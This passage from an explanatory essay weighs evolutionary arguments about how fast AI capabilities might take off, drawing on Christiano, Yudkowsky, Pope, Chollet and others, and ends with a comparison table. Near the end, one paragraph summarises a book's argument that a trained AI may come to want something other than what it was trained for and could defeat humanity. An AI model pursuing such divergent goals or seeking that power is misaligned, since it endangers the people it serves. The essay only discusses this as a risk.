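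On the second question, Ngo pointed out that researchers can overlook good ideas for years. The AI field neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in their book *Perceptrons*. An idea found late could cause a larger jump than the same idea found early, because developers would have many more chips to use it on. Developers may also be unable to specify the abilities they want, and end up training systems on whatever they can easily measure.

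Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that simple changes must have existed, since humans evolved. He thought that what evolution and AI developers each select for matters much more than how cleverly they select. He argued that even clumsy developers should make fairly steady progress in usefulness if they keep choosing the more useful system. He compared this to studying physics for years and then learning abstract algebra for relativity, where tests would show a sudden jump in algebra but not in physics.

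Shah's answer seems right about abilities that developers measure and reward. It is less reassuring about abilities that nobody tests for, which could improve as suddenly as his algebra did. Ngo also doubted that a better target would have made much difference. He leaned slightly towards expecting a jump like the human one even if someone had bred monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation.

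In 2021 Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they lack generality. Building a nuclear power station requires chemistry, metallurgy and physics, which no animal's ancestors needed. Selection for chipping stone and outwitting other people happened to produce a brain that could learn all three, by changing relatively few genes. He inferred that a small change in a mind's design can let it learn many new fields at once. He also rejected the idea that 95% of a technology should bring even 10% of its effect, and asked which earlier company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value.

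His reply shows that Christiano can't simply assume that progress will be smooth. But it also attributes to genes results that took hundreds of thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. The tests of toddlers and apes suggest that this knowledge explains a large part of the difference between humans and apes. So far, AI progress has been closer to what Christiano predicted. Language models were helping scientists and programmers well before they could do all of either job, though a later jump remains possible.

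AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* supports Christiano's view. It measures a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress a single advance is worth, and finds that jumps of more than about ten years are rare in technology. AI Impacts doubts that humans are disproportionately better than earlier hominids at the things evolution rewarded, such as prospering physically and socially in the short term. It thinks that if someone had selected for human-like achievements, a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain could probably have been human-like but somewhat less capable. Similarly, if extra computing power brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time they reached human-level AI, so they couldn't suddenly discover those gains.

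All of this concerns how abruptly AI raises productivity. Suppose that AI eventually makes researchers 1,000 times as productive. It could do so in one jump or through about ten successive doublings, and Christiano's reply is a reason to expect the doublings. His reply would apply equally if AI could only ever make researchers twice as productive, because that improvement could also come in small steps. It therefore leaves open how large the technological return is. Christiano does expect a large one. He thinks AI slightly short of incredible intelligence would already make the economy grow almost as fast as incredibly intelligent AI would. Although he favors the gradual path, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

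### Learning that death no longer destroys

A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad leap in an AI system's abilities. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that human abilities jumped because culture eased a bottleneck that AI doesn't have. Nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, and only its genes carry improvements to the next generation. Culture let humans pass on some of what they had learned.

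By his estimate, a brain that learns something twice a second makes about 1.2 billion small updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, knowledge still grows about 100,000 times as fast as evolution could add it. On this account, hominids' individual abilities had been rising smoothly for a long time, and their achievements grew much faster once they could pass on what they learned.

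AI developers waste much less learning than this. Pope points out that they put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than training millions of small ones and deleting them. They start again with each new model, but each uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the old training would speed up progress only modestly.

The factor of 100,000 shouldn't be taken literally, because one adjustment in a brain is very different from one generation of selection. AI may also have a smaller bottleneck of the same kind. If a system works on a problem for a week and its developer then clears its memory, the lessons are lost, and a practical way to keep them could speed up progress. But Pope has identified a cause of the human jump that doesn't require any sudden change in the brain, so anyone who uses the jump as a precedent for AI has to show that AI is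 losing a comparable amount of learning.

Yudkowsky had considered a similar explanation in 2013. He accepted that the huge return to human intelligence might be mostly a one-time gain from being able to accumulate knowledge, which more intelligence could not repeat. He answered that humans may have only just begun to benefit from this ability. People pass on skills slowly through speech and writing, whereas AI systems could copy skills directly, as if thousands of Einsteins could read one another's minds. He acknowledged that the first small amount of accumulation could still have brought most of the gain.

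Pope describes two ways a fast takeoff could happen. AI could contribute more to AI research than people do, or AI systems could gather the data they need to learn new skills, for example by running a rapid series of biology experiments. He expects either to produce smaller jumps than culture gave humans. Like Christiano's reply, this is a forecast about speed, and it leaves open how large the eventual payoff will be.

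### Intelligence and its surroundings

In his essay, Chollet raises a more basic doubt about whether a mind can achieve much by itself. He argues that intelligence always depends on a body, an upbringing and a civilisation. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have known one language of perhaps 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. Chollet compares improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't increase output if the rest of the factory can't keep up. He concludes that a superhuman AI in today's world would probably achieve no more than a clever person.

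His gifted forager is in the same position as the sailor who had learned none of the ten Arctic techniques. An AI system can start with much of civilisation's written knowledge, so the forager's small return to intelligence is a reason to expect a larger return for AI, at least until some other bottleneck limits it.

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems, including by using technology. A modern engineer may be no more intelligent than a Stone Age toolmaker and still have far more techne. Chollet's examples combine the two, but his evidence is mostly about techne and does not show how much techne a more intelligent system could get from the same tools.

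Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replies that the real world contains only a small, patterned part of those problems. His example is an eighteenth-century rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss this chance of landing heads:

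- (M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next toss about a two-thirds chance of landing heads. The rule starts with no information about which way the coin is biased, yet within a few hundred tosses it predicts almost as well as someone who knew the bias from the start. It gives no advantage on a fair coin, but it works for any bias. Human minds can detect more complicated patterns than this rule can, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why a machine couldn't detect more than a human.

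He accepts that any mind needs experience, but denies that it must need a lot. AlphaGo Zero, for example, needed only three days to surpass human players. This is a good answer to the claim that a mind's ability can't exceed that of its culture, but a program can't learn how a drug affects the liver by playing against itself.

Chollet's other evidence is that people with exceptional IQs don't solve outstanding problems or take control of their surroundings in proportion to their ability. Yudkowsky objects that people are all built to the same design. If a mental mechanism needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, too few for selection to develop it. Einstein's brain could therefore have been somewhat better than other people's, but not a fundamentally new kind, and no human brain has ever run 10,000 times as fast as the others.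 As with the Swedish executives, the range of human ability is too narrow to show what far greater intelligence could do.

The two also disagree about whether brains are a bottleneck in AI research. Chollet says they never were. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast but have ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might speed up fiftyfold. He also guesses that computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up today's research at most fivefold.

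These guesses fit together only if researchers can change how they work. By Amdahl's law, a fivefold gain from faster computers would mean that projects spend about 80% of their time waiting for computers, so even instant thinking would make them only 25% faster. To get close to a fiftyfold gain, researchers would have to learn the same things from much smaller experiments. Yudkowsky expects them to run less ambitious experiments, but Davidson disagrees with Erdil and Barnett about whether researchers could learn enough from these.

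Chollet also argued that science advances at a steady rate however many people and tools it has. His example was mathematics, which he said was not advancing much faster than in 1920. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent decades but blamed badly run institutions. The AI proofs of 2026 overturned the example, although they don't show whether laboratory sciences will speed up as much.

### Newer versions of the arguments

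*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a scenario that was common in discussions of AI a decade or two earlier. A small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025), Byrnes, who studies the brain in order to make AI safe, says he expects language models to plateau, so their steady progress so far is not strong evidence against a sudden leap by some other kind of system.

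A forecast of this kind depends on a new algorithm greatly improving cognitive ability. The human brain is relevant because it proves that a compact, energy-efficient system can learn science, and it would prove this equally well if clever foragers had raised no more children than others. It can't show how hard the algorithm is to find, or how quickly a system using it could turn ability into machines and influence.

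*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is known for using evolution differently, to argue that a system trained to behave in a certain way may end up wanting something else. Selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people invented contraception. This argument is about motives, so it doesn't depend on either return to intelligence. The book's larger warning does depend on the technological return, because an AI system with the wrong goals could defeat humanity only if its ability brought it enormous power.

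Other recent writers rely less on evolution because they have data from AI itself. Davidson and Houlden estimated r from the history of software, and METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Their figures concern the technological return in AI research, so they are much more relevant to forecasting takeoff than a count of surviving children. These writers still have to assume that gains in AI research would carry over to medicine, manufacturing or politics. Patel's 2026 argument that power comes from authority and cooperation resembles Chollet's, but it emphasizes institutions where Chollet emphasized upbringing and tools.

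The table gives the evidence behind each of the main arguments and the assumption it needs to reach its conclusion.

| Argument | Premise | Payoff in the premise | Payoff the conclusion needs | Assumption that would join them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Selection stopped raising human intelligence | Fitness, after subtracting the drawbacks of a larger brain | Discoveries and machines from ability above the human level | Extra ability stops helping engineers where it stopped helping foragers |
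| Hominid growth (Yudkowsky) | Hominid brains improved without an obvious slowdown | Fitness gained from each mutation | Ability gained from each improvement to an AI system, and output gained from that ability | Equal gains in fitness came from equal gains in ability, and the trend continues beyond humans |
| Chimpanzees | A small biological change came before language and science | Achievements of a whole species with accumulated knowledge | A sudden rise in what AI systems can achieve | The change in the brain caused most of the gap, and AI has a similar change ahead of it |
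| Changing selection pressures (Christiano) | Evolution didn't select for technology, but developers select for usefulness | Fitness for chimpanzees, usefulness for AI | Steady growth in usefulness, whatever its eventual size | Developers notice and pursue most simple improvements |
| Culture (Pope) | Culture saved learning that death used to destroy | Knowledge passed on in each generation | The speed of AI progress, whatever its eventual size | AI developers have no comparable store of wasted learning |
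| Surroundings (Chollet) | Gifted people achieve little without a civilisation and don't dominate one | Personal achievement | Output of AI systems that start with civilisation's knowledge | AI can't gain experience, tools and cooperation much faster than people do |
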